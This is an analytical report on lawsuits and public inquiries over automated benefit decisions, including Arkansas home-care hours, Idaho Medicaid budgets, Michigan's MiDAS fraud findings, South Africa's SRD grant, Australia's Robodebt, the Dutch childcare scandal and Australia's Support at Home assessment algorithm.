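The plaintiffs calculated that, across the whole programme, the change had reduced hours for 47% of recipients and increased them for 43%. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) recount in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* that officials cited the increases to defend the formula. The split does not show who was right, because even a perfect formula would have cut hours for many people and raised them for many others if nurses had been generous to some and strict with others.

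The Arkansas Department of Human Services first argued that recipients had to use its own appeals process before going to court. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Supreme Court of Arkansas rejected that argument and upheld a temporary order against the formula. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the rules behind the formula. He barred the department from using the formula until it adopted those rules properly, according to Arkansas Online's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

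The recipients could make this argument only because a formula had replaced the nurses. Arkansas law requires an agency to announce a rule that sets everyone's hours, but a nurse can set one person's hours without consulting the public.

The notice argument had limits, though. Griffen could rule on it without deciding how much help Yarra needed or what to do about the miscoding of cerebral palsy, and an agency can fix a lack of notice by giving notice. The department had an emergency rule approved within days. A week after his first ruling, Griffen blocked that rule too, because recipients would probably have lost hours before they could comment on it, as Arkansas Online reported in *Judge* (2018).

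Griffen also held the department in contempt for "willful defiance" of his order. The Arkansas Supreme Court overturned that finding 5–2, Arkansas Online reported, because it considered the emergency rule a way of complying. By April 2019 the department had made a new permanent rule and the trial court had lifted its ban, so the Supreme Court had nothing left to decide in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

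According to Pi and colleagues, the department restored some benefits and issued back pay but resisted an audit of the system. It abandoned RUGs after the lawsuits and a public outcry. The recipients had sued only the department, so no court considered whether the contractor that programmed the formula owed them anything.

### Idaho: a formula the state called a trade secret

Idaho used a formula to set the Medicaid budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell and recipients wanted to know why, the state claimed that the formula was a trade secret. Businesses use trade secrets to stop competitors from copying them, but Idaho had no apparent competitors in setting these budgets.

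The recipients' lawyers changed their approach and turned to *due process*, which the US Constitution requires before a state takes away a benefit to which someone is entitled. This normally means telling the person why and giving them a fair chance to object. The lawyers argued that nobody could object to a calculation that the state would not show them. Secrecy made the formula harder to criticise, but it also strengthened this argument. Pi and colleagues note that Houston's teachers, who were also refused access to the score used against them, relied on due process too and obtained a favourable settlement.

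Once the lawyers could examine the formula, they found that its data were poor. The state had derived it from records of what earlier recipients' care had cost. Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the recipients, said that officials had thrown out about two-thirds of those records because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense. Discarding this many records leaves few examples of people with unusual needs. If errors are more common in complicated cases, it can also skew the formula toward people whose care was simple to record.

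In 2016 a federal judge ruled that Idaho's budget tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process and that recipients lacked a fair way to challenge its results. This went further than the Arkansas ruling, because Idaho could not solve the problem just by announcing the same formula properly.

The defendant in the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, was Richard Armstrong, who ran the state's health and welfare department. People generally cannot sue a state in US federal court, so they sue the official in charge and ask for an order that binds that official and any successors. Such an order does not make anyone personally pay damages.

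A 2017 settlement required Idaho to replace the tool. Pi and colleagues found that the state had still not finished in 2026, 14 years after the dispute began. They conclude that being able to show who caused the harm matters most early in such disputes, while being able to enforce a promise matters most later. The recipients got a judgment in about four years, but after more than twice that time the state had not fully carried it out.

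### South Africa: bank deposits as evidence of income

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with no other means of support. It is now worth R370 a month, or about US$23. The government checks applicants against official databases and asks banks what money has come into the applicants' accounts. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and if the bank check contradicted the databases, the government went by the bank check.

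Money in an account is not always income. It may be a temporary loan or money held for someone else, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in a Wits University opinion article, *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The income limit was R624 a month, so a man with no income who borrowed R700 from a neighbour would have been over it if the loan was counted as income.

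Rejected applicants could appeal but could not submit new evidence, so the man with the loan could not prove that it was a loan. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that campaigners told the court that officials rejected 99% of appeals and that a third of the database checks were wrong. These figures come from one side, but we would expect a very high rejection rate if each appeal just repeated the original check on the same information.

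The Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued the social development minister and the benefits agency in July 2023, and the finance minister later joined the defence. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa found several of the SRD grant's regulations unconstitutional. He ruled against online-only applications and the bank and database checks, which he thought were designed to exclude eligible people, according to IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026). He also ordered the government to admit new evidence in appeals and fix late payments, as Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) explains.

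The effect of the automated checks is also hard to isolate from the figures in the judgment. When the stricter rules began, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The government approved 69% of applications both before and after the change. Most of the fall in approvals therefore came from people not applying under the new rules, perhaps because they had no phone or expected to be refused. The checks may still have turned away many eligible people, but these totals are not enough to tell.

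Twala went well beyond procedure by telling the government to raise both the grant and the income limit over time. The National Treasury says this could cost up to R139 billion a year. By comparison, eight million grants of R370 a month cost about R36 billion a year. The state conceded during the case that its appeal process was too narrow, but has fought the rest of the ruling.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. One judge questioned making online applications compulsory for applicants too poor to own a phone, according to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*. The court admitted the Global Center on AI Governance as a friend of the court, an outsider that may offer arguments. Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026) gives the centre's position that such systems can be harmful and discriminatory without safeguards.

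By 25 November the court had still not ruled. Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the delay was also holding up a permanent income support policy, because the Treasury wanted to see the judgment first. An appeal normally suspends a South African court order, so Twala's ruling may not yet have helped any rejected applicant.

### Michigan: fraud findings without an investigator

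Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, is further from guardianship, because the state was demanding money back and did not claim to be acting for anyone's good. But the people the state accused sued the agency, its officials and the software companies, so the case is a rare test of who can be held liable.

According to Gilman's *Code and Consequences* (2026), the unemployment agency launched the $47 million system in October 2013 and laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. By August 2015, the agency had accused more than 40,000 people of fraud and demanded up to four times the benefits they had received, plus interest.

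One of MiDAS's faults was that it averaged a person's quarterly earnings across every week of the quarter. If a woman earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job, MiDAS would calculate that she earned $400 every week. When she truthfully reported no earnings for the other nine weeks, it would flag each report as suspicious. Australia's Robodebt scheme later used much the same faulty averaging.

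The procedure then turned suspicion into a finding:

1. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to the person's online account. It looked back six years, so many of these people had stopped claiming and no longer checked their accounts. The agency did not email, write or phone to tell them.
2. If the person did not reply within ten days, or answered yes to one of the questions, the system recorded fraud. Nobody considered whether the person had made an innocent mistake.
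3. The agency demanded repayment without giving the facts behind the finding, and often sent the letter to the wrong address or not at all.
4. The person had 30 days to appeal, but most learned of the finding only after that time had passed.

Reviewers later checked more than 22,000 of the fraud findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. Gilman writes that the agency conducted this review, but a federal appeals court attributed it to the state's Auditor General. The review covered only about half of the accusations, and the error rate among the rest may have been different.

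The judges who heard individual appeals noticed the problem early. One called the agency's evidence "laughable, were it not such a serious matter". By 2014 there were enough such cases to alert the agency, but it kept the system running for another year. Agency managers complained about critical judges to a senior official in the hearing system, who put pressure on those judges, according to newspaper reporting that Gilman cites. The judges could correct individual cases but could not stop the system.

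Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in 2015, under pressure from the federal government, a class action and the press. In 2017 it refunded $20.8 million, dropped criminal charges against 186 people and passed a law requiring a human to take part in fraud decisions. That year's settlement in *Zynda v. Arwood* also committed the agency to human review, but claimants have since accused it of breaking the agreement.

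The main class action for damages, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, took much longer. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court let the claimants seek money from the agency for due process violations. The agency settled for $20 million in 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began. A separate $55 million settlement, for people who had to repay benefits before their appeals ended, was awaiting approval in April 2025.

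### Who had to answer

In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, four of the people whom MiDAS had accused sued several state officials and three contractors behind the system in 2017. A federal judge found their due process claims plausible in 2018, but an appeals court dismissed the claims against the officials in 2023. The following year, one contractor settled for $120,000 and another for $60,000, without any court finding them liable.

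The state's 2017 refunds and the *Bauserman* settlement came to almost $41 million. The two contractors that had worked on the $47 million system together paid less than half of one percent as much, so taxpayers and others who fund the state bore nearly all the cost.

| Case | Who was sued | Main legal ground | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ledgerwood*, Arkansas | State department | Inadequate public notice | Some back pay and restored benefits | Just over two years |
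| *K.W.*, Idaho | Director, on the department's behalf | Due process | A replacement tool, still incomplete | 14 years |
| Relief grant, South Africa | Two ministers and the benefits agency | Constitutional rights | Regulations struck down, appeal pending | Over three years |
| *Bauserman*, Michigan | State agency | Due process | $20 million | About a decade |
| *Cahoo*, Michigan | Officials and three contractors | Due process | $180,000 from two contractors, officials dismissed | About seven years |

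Notice and a fair chance to object are the most common grounds in the table. Judges are used to these questions and can answer them without working out how many hours of care someone needs. But some judges also looked beyond procedure. The Idaho judge examined how reliable the formula was, and Twala ruled on what should count as evidence of income, although the South African ruling may not survive the appeal.

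The evidence that courts rarely hold designers responsible is weaker than it appears, because only the *Cahoo* plaintiffs sued one. Designers are harder to sue. Due process limits governments, so a claimant suing a private contractor has to persuade the court that the contractor was acting for the state. A claimant seeking damages from an official has to show what that official did, which is difficult when managers, programmers and suppliers divided the work. Officials can also claim immunity, as caseworkers can.

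A government can hold a supplier accountable more easily than the people affected can, because it has a contract with the supplier. Indiana won $78 million from IBM over the state's failed welfare automation project, while an administrative challenge to the same project by people who depended on benefits failed. An agency can make contractors liable for mistakes in the contract, but the money will go to the agency unless the contract also protects the people affected.

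Companies that sell software to private customers have not always avoided legal consequences either. Workday, whose software screens job applicants, argued that it only supplied a tool and employers made the decisions. Pi and colleagues report that a court rejected this argument and let the case continue. SafeRent, which scores people who want to rent a home, paid about $2.3 million and changed its algorithm. Both cases rest on discrimination law, which may help few people with the complaint made in Arkansas, that the formula gave them too little care regardless of what group they belonged to.

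A formula is no worse than a nurse on personal liability, because courts seldom made individual caseworkers pay before automation and seldom make individual officials pay now. The department was the main defendant in each successful case, and using a formula made it harder for the department to blame one careless employee. Michigan, for example, could not blame a rogue investigator for wrongly accusing 20,000 people, because it had dismissed its investigators.

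### How typical these cases are

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gathers 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, 30 of them about government benefits. Pi and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes in depth, including protests and complaints as well as lawsuits. Both collections include the Arkansas and Idaho cases.

Stewart's figures seem encouraging. Of the 23 benefits cases that had ended, the challengers succeeded in 21, or 91%. Across all subjects they succeeded in 85%. The main difference was whether they could get evidence about how the system worked:

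| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

A detailed explanation of the decision did not make up for a lack of evidence. All four challengers who had such an explanation but no evidence lost. Among challengers with evidence, those who had received a detailed explanation won about as often as those who had received none. This supports the Idaho lawyers' argument about secrecy. A recipient who is told that her budget fell because her needs score fell still cannot tell whether the score was calculated correctly.

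Stewart proposes letting the people affected run an auditor's test themselves by changing a few facts in their own case. A woman in Arkansas could have removed cerebral palsy from her answers, and if her hours of care had stayed the same or gone up, she would have had evidence to show a judge. The test would also have cost her much less than a lawsuit.

Stewart coded every case alone, and he counted access to evidence as partial if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system. People who can do that probably have stronger cases anyway. He also describes three cases as lost despite access to evidence, but elsewhere lists them as having had no access. He lists *Cahoo* as unresolved, although the contractors had settled before his cut-off date. A few such mistakes can't explain the gap between 93% and 9%, but Stewart himself says that the gap almost certainly reflects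 which cases people bring and does not prove that evidence causes success.

Stewart also defines "success" broadly, counting any judgment or court order for the challengers, any formal finding against the defendant, and any settlement of at least $50,000. Idaho is a success by this standard, but Pi and colleagues list it among the disputes with little or no result so far because the state has not finished replacing the tool. Someone whose budget was too low in 2012 and who is still waiting for the new tool would probably agree with Pi and colleagues.

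Pi and colleagues also found disputes that ended within a year. When British students protested in 2020 against an algorithm that had set their exam grades, the government quickly went back to teachers' assessments. The harm was obvious, everybody knew who had caused it, and a replacement was ready. Care formulas less often have a ready replacement. Arkansas could not simply return to its nurses' discretion, because the federal agency that approved the programme had said it would not accept that.

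Only about seven of Stewart's 30 benefits cases concern care, disability or child protection, and none is about a court-appointed guardian. The rest range from exam grades to visa applications. So there is hardly any law yet on replacing a guardian with a formula, and the Arkansas and Idaho cases are the closest comparison.

Both collections also leave out failures that nobody challenged, and systems that work well rarely end up in court, so the success rates cannot show how often formulas go wrong. A lawyer is more likely to take a case if the client has lost nine hours of care than if she has lost one, even when a formula has cut one hour each from thousands of people. Well-funded challengers, such as government agencies and large civil rights groups, obtained evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases, but most people on Medicaid do not have such help.

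The two collections also can't show whether a formula is easier to challenge than a caseworker, because neither includes lawsuits about decisions people made without a formula. A fair comparison would follow two similar groups, one assessed by nurses and the other by a formula, and count how many people in each complained, found a lawyer and got their hours back. It would also have to count people who persuaded a nurse to change her mind over the phone, since they never needed to go to court.

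## Public inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Arkansas and Michigan lawsuits mostly ended without establishing which senior officials had known that a formula was wrong, or when they had known. Public inquiries into Robodebt in Australia and the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands set out to answer those questions. Neither scandal involved a paternalistic decision, but nobody has yet examined the files behind a home-care formula as thoroughly.

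### How averaging invented debts

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services instead averaged income, much as Michigan's MiDAS did. It took a person's annual earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over the period the employer had reported, often the whole year. If the average was higher than what the person had declared for a fortnight on benefits, the department treated the difference as undeclared income.

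Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports earning nothing for the other half. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
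| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$100 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$400 |

She has received exactly what the law allows, but the calculation shows a debt of A$5,200. A 10% penalty would make it A$5,720. The department had good reason to know that averaging was unreliable, because its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts officers had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

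The practice of comparing benefit and tax records predated Robodebt. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described the older procedure in an overview reproduced in the blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Each year the department selected about 20,000 files with large discrepancies. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to give more precise figures. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week.

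Recipients now had to prove that they did not owe anything. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Letters went to addresses people had left long ago. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website. Someone who truthfully confirmed her annual earnings online could still be harmed, because she got no warning that the department would then average them. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

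### From the lawyers to the Cabinet

Human Services ran the payments, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind them. In late 2014 lawyers in Social Services advised that debts calculated by averaging might not comply with the legislation. A memo to ministers in February 2015 included the department's view that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the memo on 20 February and agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes.

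By 3 March officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and that the way the department assessed income would not change. The plan still covered 866,857 cases and projected nearly the same savings, which would have been impossible without averaging. Cabinet's budget committee approved it on 25 March.

Further warnings followed over the next four years:

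| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Only about 40% of people in the pilots made contact, so most of the rest would have their income averaged | The department launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilot |
| January 2017 | A member of staff told a journalist that many debts were wrong | The department called the claims incorrect, but introduced a manual check |
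| August 2018 | Outside solicitors concluded in draft advice that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for a debt that a recipient had challenged in court | The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case, and sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |

The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, confirmed in September 2019 that income averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone two months later, about five years after its own lawyers first raised the problem.

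Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, also ruled that income averaging could not prove a debt. The department that could change the rule chose not to, and the tribunal had no power to do so itself. Human Services corrected each of those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It should have referred the rulings to Social Services so that the two departments could decide whether to appeal. The rulings were easy to ignore because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

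The best chance to stop the scheme early came in 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. Social Services first gave him new legal advice defending averaging as a "last resort", but not the 2014 advice that contradicted it. When he asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 document and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the plan to meet their concerns. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report for the next two years to defend the scheme.

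The Commission also found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services in 2017, knew that the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by the campaign group Self Employed Australia, includes the Commission's account of his response to the member of staff who had gone to the press. Within 15 minutes of hearing about the allegations, he had dictated a reply for the journalist that did not address the incorrect debts.

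### What happened to the people responsible

In 2020 the government promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It also settled a class action for A$112 million. Evidence from the Royal Commission later gave the claimants grounds to challenge that settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The podcast *Rick Morton unpacks the NACC robodebt report* puts compensation at A$2.4 billion, but that figure must include cancelled debts, and much of the money people received was a refund of what they had paid.

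Sixteen people were referred to the Australian Public Service Commission, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. In September 2024 that commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of Human Services, had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Officials who still worked for the government could face demotion or a fine, but most of the 12 had left.

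The Royal Commission had also referred six people, named in a sealed chapter, to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate because, according to its *Operation Myrtleford additional information*, the Royal Commission had already examined the conduct exhaustively. An official inspector then found that the head of the NACC had not sufficiently removed himself from that decision, despite declaring a conflict of interest. An independent former judge reconsidered the matter in February 2025 and decided that the NACC should investigate.

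The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), in March. A deputy commissioner found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had misled colleagues at Social Services in 2015 by telling them that the plan would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman in 2017. Both had retired. The deputy commissioner cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services when the scheme began.

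Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted as a result. The NACC can make witnesses answer questions, but their answers cannot be used against them in a criminal trial. Withnell, for instance, admitted when compelled to answer that he had always known the plan involved averaging and that he had drafted the changes that made it look otherwise. The deputy commissioner thought a court would be left with reasonable doubt without those admissions.

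The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission thought he must have seen the conflict between the February memo, which called for new legislation, and the Cabinet proposal, which said none was needed. It rejected his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. The NACC heard from several officials that compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort when they could not find better information. It also accepted that a minister taking 51 proposals through Cabinet's budget committee would rely on his department's assurance that no legislation was needed. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the NACC's findings as clearing him.

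The NACC cleared the minister of corruption, which requires something like dishonesty. That finding does not settle whether he did his job well, and the NACC stressed that serious maladministration is not necessarily corrupt. Its explanation describes a clear case of the problem of many hands, with no computer involved at any stage. The minister relied on the head of his department, who relied on his deputy, who said she relied on assurances from Human Services, where the branch that designed the plan had a "profound ignorance of social security law".

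### Whether software hid responsibility in Australia

The Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023), a press release from an Australian AI research centre, attributes the whole affair to ordinary human decisions applied at scale. The centre has an obvious interest in saying so, but good evidence supports it. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, and staff also relied on annual tax data when people did not reply. The online system later worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff. Staff could therefore raise false debts without much help from a computer if their instructions told them to.

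Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that many people saw the flaws but trusted the automated system anyway, partly because people dislike uncertainty. This may describe some junior staff, but it doesn't explain well the conduct of senior officials, who were not deferring to a computer when they removed mention of income averaging from a Cabinet document or kept legal advice from the Ombudsman.

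Automation did remove the people most likely to notice a mistake. A compliance officer who rang an employer would have learned that the woman in the example lost her job in December. The Royal Commission said the rules that replaced the officer had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". Because officers made inquiries first, they averaged incomes only in the few cases where those inquiries failed. The scheme averaged hundreds of thousands of incomes without inquiring, so the NACC's finding that averaging was an old practice does less to excuse the scheme than it might seem.

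The debt notices gave no explanation, so recipients could not tell what had gone wrong. But when ministers and officials defended the scheme in public, they mostly cited a lawyer's advice and an ombudsman's report rather than the software. This fits the idea of agency laundering quite well, except that the supposedly neutral parties were human.

### The Dutch recovery rule

In the Netherlands, the tax office pays childcare benefit in advance, and parents cover the rest of the cost. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule to parents who could not show that they had paid their full share. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit covers €9,000, and a mother pays €900 of the remaining €1,000. A proportionate rule would take back about €90 because she is €100 short, but the tax office demanded all €9,000.

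Thousands of parents received demands like this, often covering several years at once. If the tax office decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, it also refused her an affordable repayment plan. Some families lost their homes.

The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, upheld the rule for years, accepting that the law left the tax office no choice. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that the tax office could have reduced the benefit in proportion. Parliament had not amended the relevant wording in the meantime, so the harshness came from how officials and judges read the law as well as from the law itself. The court later apologised. A parent who appealed before 2019 would have lost despite having a human judge, a hearing and written reasons.

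### The model and the people who used it

From 2013 the tax office also used a risk-selection model to decide which applications to check. The model scored applications by their similarity to earlier correct and incorrect ones, and officials examined those with the highest scores. For part of that time, one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International pointed out in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials had to look for problems in an application without knowing why it had scored highly. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a problem as small as a missing receipt could ruin a family.

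Some of the worst treatment came from human investigators acting without the model. In 2014 a team of fraud investigators suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of about 300 parents who used it, without first establishing whether each parent had done anything wrong. Many had a second nationality. The National Ombudsman criticised this in 2017 and called for compensation. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax office, advised in a memo that the office had acted unlawfully and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The episode closely parallels that of the Australian advice of 2014.

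The tax office also kept a blacklist of about 270,000 people, in which staff recorded suspicions of fraud, sometimes on very little evidence. Many of those people did not know they were listed. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in 2022 for the blacklist. It found that staff had been told to judge the risk of fraud partly by people's nationality and appearance. Both fines moved money within the state, so they put the wrongdoing on record without penalising any official.

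The crackdown that politicians demanded after a fraud scandal in 2013, which officials carried out zealously and judges allowed, explains more of the damage to Dutch families than the software does. The model influenced whom the tax office examined, but the recovery rule determined what happened to them, so with an unbiased model the tax office would still have ruined families, though different ones. The software does explain much of the discrimination. It converted prejudice into a score that directed officials towards poorer and foreign families and left those families with nothing they could challenge. Parents who suspected that their nationality had counted against them were right, although for years they could not prove it.

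### Resignations, compensation and children in care

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, came out a month later and blamed the government, the tax office, the courts and parliament itself, which had passed the strict laws. The government resigned in January 2021, two months before an election. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, was leading a new government a year later. Prosecutors had meanwhile declined to bring charges, because Dutch law shields the state from prosecution and they found no grounds to charge individual officials.

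A second committee, with a broader task and more time, concluded in *Blind to People and the Law* (2024) that all three branches of the state had failed and that the same thing could happen again.

The government offered affected parents at least €30,000 each. About 69,000 applied, and the state has accepted more than half of them as victims. To recover losses above the standard amount, parents whom the tax office had ruined over missing paperwork have to document those losses, which has taken many of them years.

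The Dutch scandal's most direct connection to guardianship is that some affected parents had children placed in care. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 such children for 2015 to 2020, and the total later passed 2,000 as the period was extended and the state recognised more victims. Many people took these figures to mean that the tax office had caused the removals.

Families in poverty come into contact with child protection more often anyway, so the number of affected families who faced child protection measures cannot show that the scandal caused those measures. In 2022 Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar unaffected ones and found no sign that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely. This is good evidence against a large average effect, but it does not rule out that debt was decisive in particular cases, since official records contain little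 about a family's stress or arguments. To find out, somebody would have to reopen the individual files and ask whether the social workers and judges knew that the state had caused the debts, and whether they would have decided differently if they had known.

### What an inquiry can and cannot do

Human Services could end a lawsuit by cancelling the debt, which would leave the judge nothing to decide, but it could not end a public inquiry that way. The Robodebt Royal Commission issued 180 notices to produce documents, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. The Commission could trace one sentence in a Cabinet proposal back through several drafts and ask each person who had edited it why. A court hearing a single recipient's appeal would have no reason to do this, because the recipient needs to show only that she does not owe the money.

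An inquiry can also criticise people who broke no law, including judges and members of parliament. But it cannot fine anyone or order compensation, and it depends on other bodies to act on its findings. In Australia, their work took nearly three more years and led to no prosecutions.

Inquiries also start late, because governments rarely choose to investigate themselves while a policy is still saving them money. The Royal Commission began in August 2022, after a change of government and almost three years after averaging stopped. The Dutch committee first questioned witnesses three years after the Ombudsman called for compensation.

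Ombudsmen and auditors are supposed to step in sooner, and some of the 57 recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) would make that easier. The report calls for a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman, published business rules, and a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, which would matter just as much for a formula that sets levels of aged care. Officials told the NACC in February 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on the Ombudsman and most of those on legal advice.

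In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such disasters. Carney is a former tribunal member whose legal criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 request for outside advice. His doubts seem justified, because the lawyers at Social Services identified the fault in 2014 without seeing any code, and an auditor with full access to the software could have told ministers little that their departments did not already know.

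## Australia's aged-care assessments, where the power to override was removed

On 1 November 2025, a little over two years after the Robodebt Royal Commission reported, Australia introduced Support at Home, a programme that uses an algorithm to determine how much home care older people receive. Trained assessors still interview each applicant, but they can no longer override the result. The programme is therefore the closest available test of what happens to accountability when humans lose the power to override a care decision.

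Like the nurses in Arkansas, though, Australian assessors also ration public money, so the comparison with guardians is only approximate.

### From the interview to a budget

Emails and briefing notes that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe most of the process:

1. An assessor interviews the person at home or by telephone. About one assessment in four happens by phone, according to Weisenberger (2026), in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*.
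2. The assessor enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. It includes 11 standard clinical tests, for example of memory or mobility, and the assessor uses those that seem relevant.
3. An algorithm looks first at what the person can do, then at how well their needs are already being met, and finally at "compounding factors" that make their situation harder than that of others with similar abilities.
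4. The algorithm puts the person in one of eight funding levels, worth roughly A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year when the programme began. It can also direct them to a more basic programme or find them ineligible.
5. An *assessment delegate*, who has the legal power to make the decision, approves the result. The Aged Care Act requires her to follow criteria set out in the government's rules, so she cannot choose a different level.

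The order of the third step matters. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee from the official who monitors the system, argues that the algorithm gives too much weight to physical ability at the start. For example, a man with dementia may be physically able to shower but forget to turn off the hot water. The algorithm may steer him towards a low level before it considers his dementia.

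A separate algorithm decides how long he waits, by adding up points:

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Needs home support urgently | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
| Has waited more than six months and lives in a small rural town or remote area | 1 |

Five points make a case "urgent", which should bring care within a month. Someone with one point or none has "standard" priority and can expect to wait seven to eight months.

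A woman with dementia who lives alone in Sydney and urgently needs help scores four points. However fast her health is failing, she can get a fifth only if she is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, or risks losing her home. On 31 December 2025, only 129 of the 131,366 people in the queue, about one in a thousand, were classed as urgent.

People with motor neurone disease, which progressively paralyses and kills them, faced the same limit. In June 2026 the government amended the rules to give five points to anyone with that diagnosis. This helped all of them at once, but it only shortens their wait and doesn't change anyone's funding level. People with other fast-moving illnesses still score as they did before.

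### How assessors lost the override

According to Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, the department promised assessors an override in its early guidance. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, told the aged-care news site HelloCare (2026) that the group had intended the tool to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments. She called the final version a betrayal of that intention.

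The department had earlier left the question open. It ran a three-month trial of the questionnaire in 2023 and asked the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry understood that the department would test the algorithm thoroughly before using it, and that the results would help determine how much final responsibility a human would keep. The plan for 2024–25 was to run the algorithm alongside human funding decisions.

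By mid-October 2025, officials had concluded that the law ruled out an override. On 14 October they circulated notes stating that funding levels must follow the criteria in the rules. On 31 October, the day before the launch, the department published a new manual and telephoned the organisations that employ the assessors. According to the call script, staff "must" accept the algorithm's result for ongoing home support. Assessors who heard about the change that day had no time to object, although HelloCare's claim that the override disappeared without any announcement is not quite right. According to Liao, officials later acknowledged at a Senate hearing that they had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates beforehand.

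The department told assessment organisations that the change rested on "clear legal guidance". When it released the emails, it withheld several pages under the exemption for legal advice, so outsiders cannot check how clear the guidance was. In any case, the government wrote the rules, and it amended them for people with motor neurone disease within days of announcing that it would. The wording of the rules therefore explains why a delegate could not depart from the result, but not why the government wanted that restriction.

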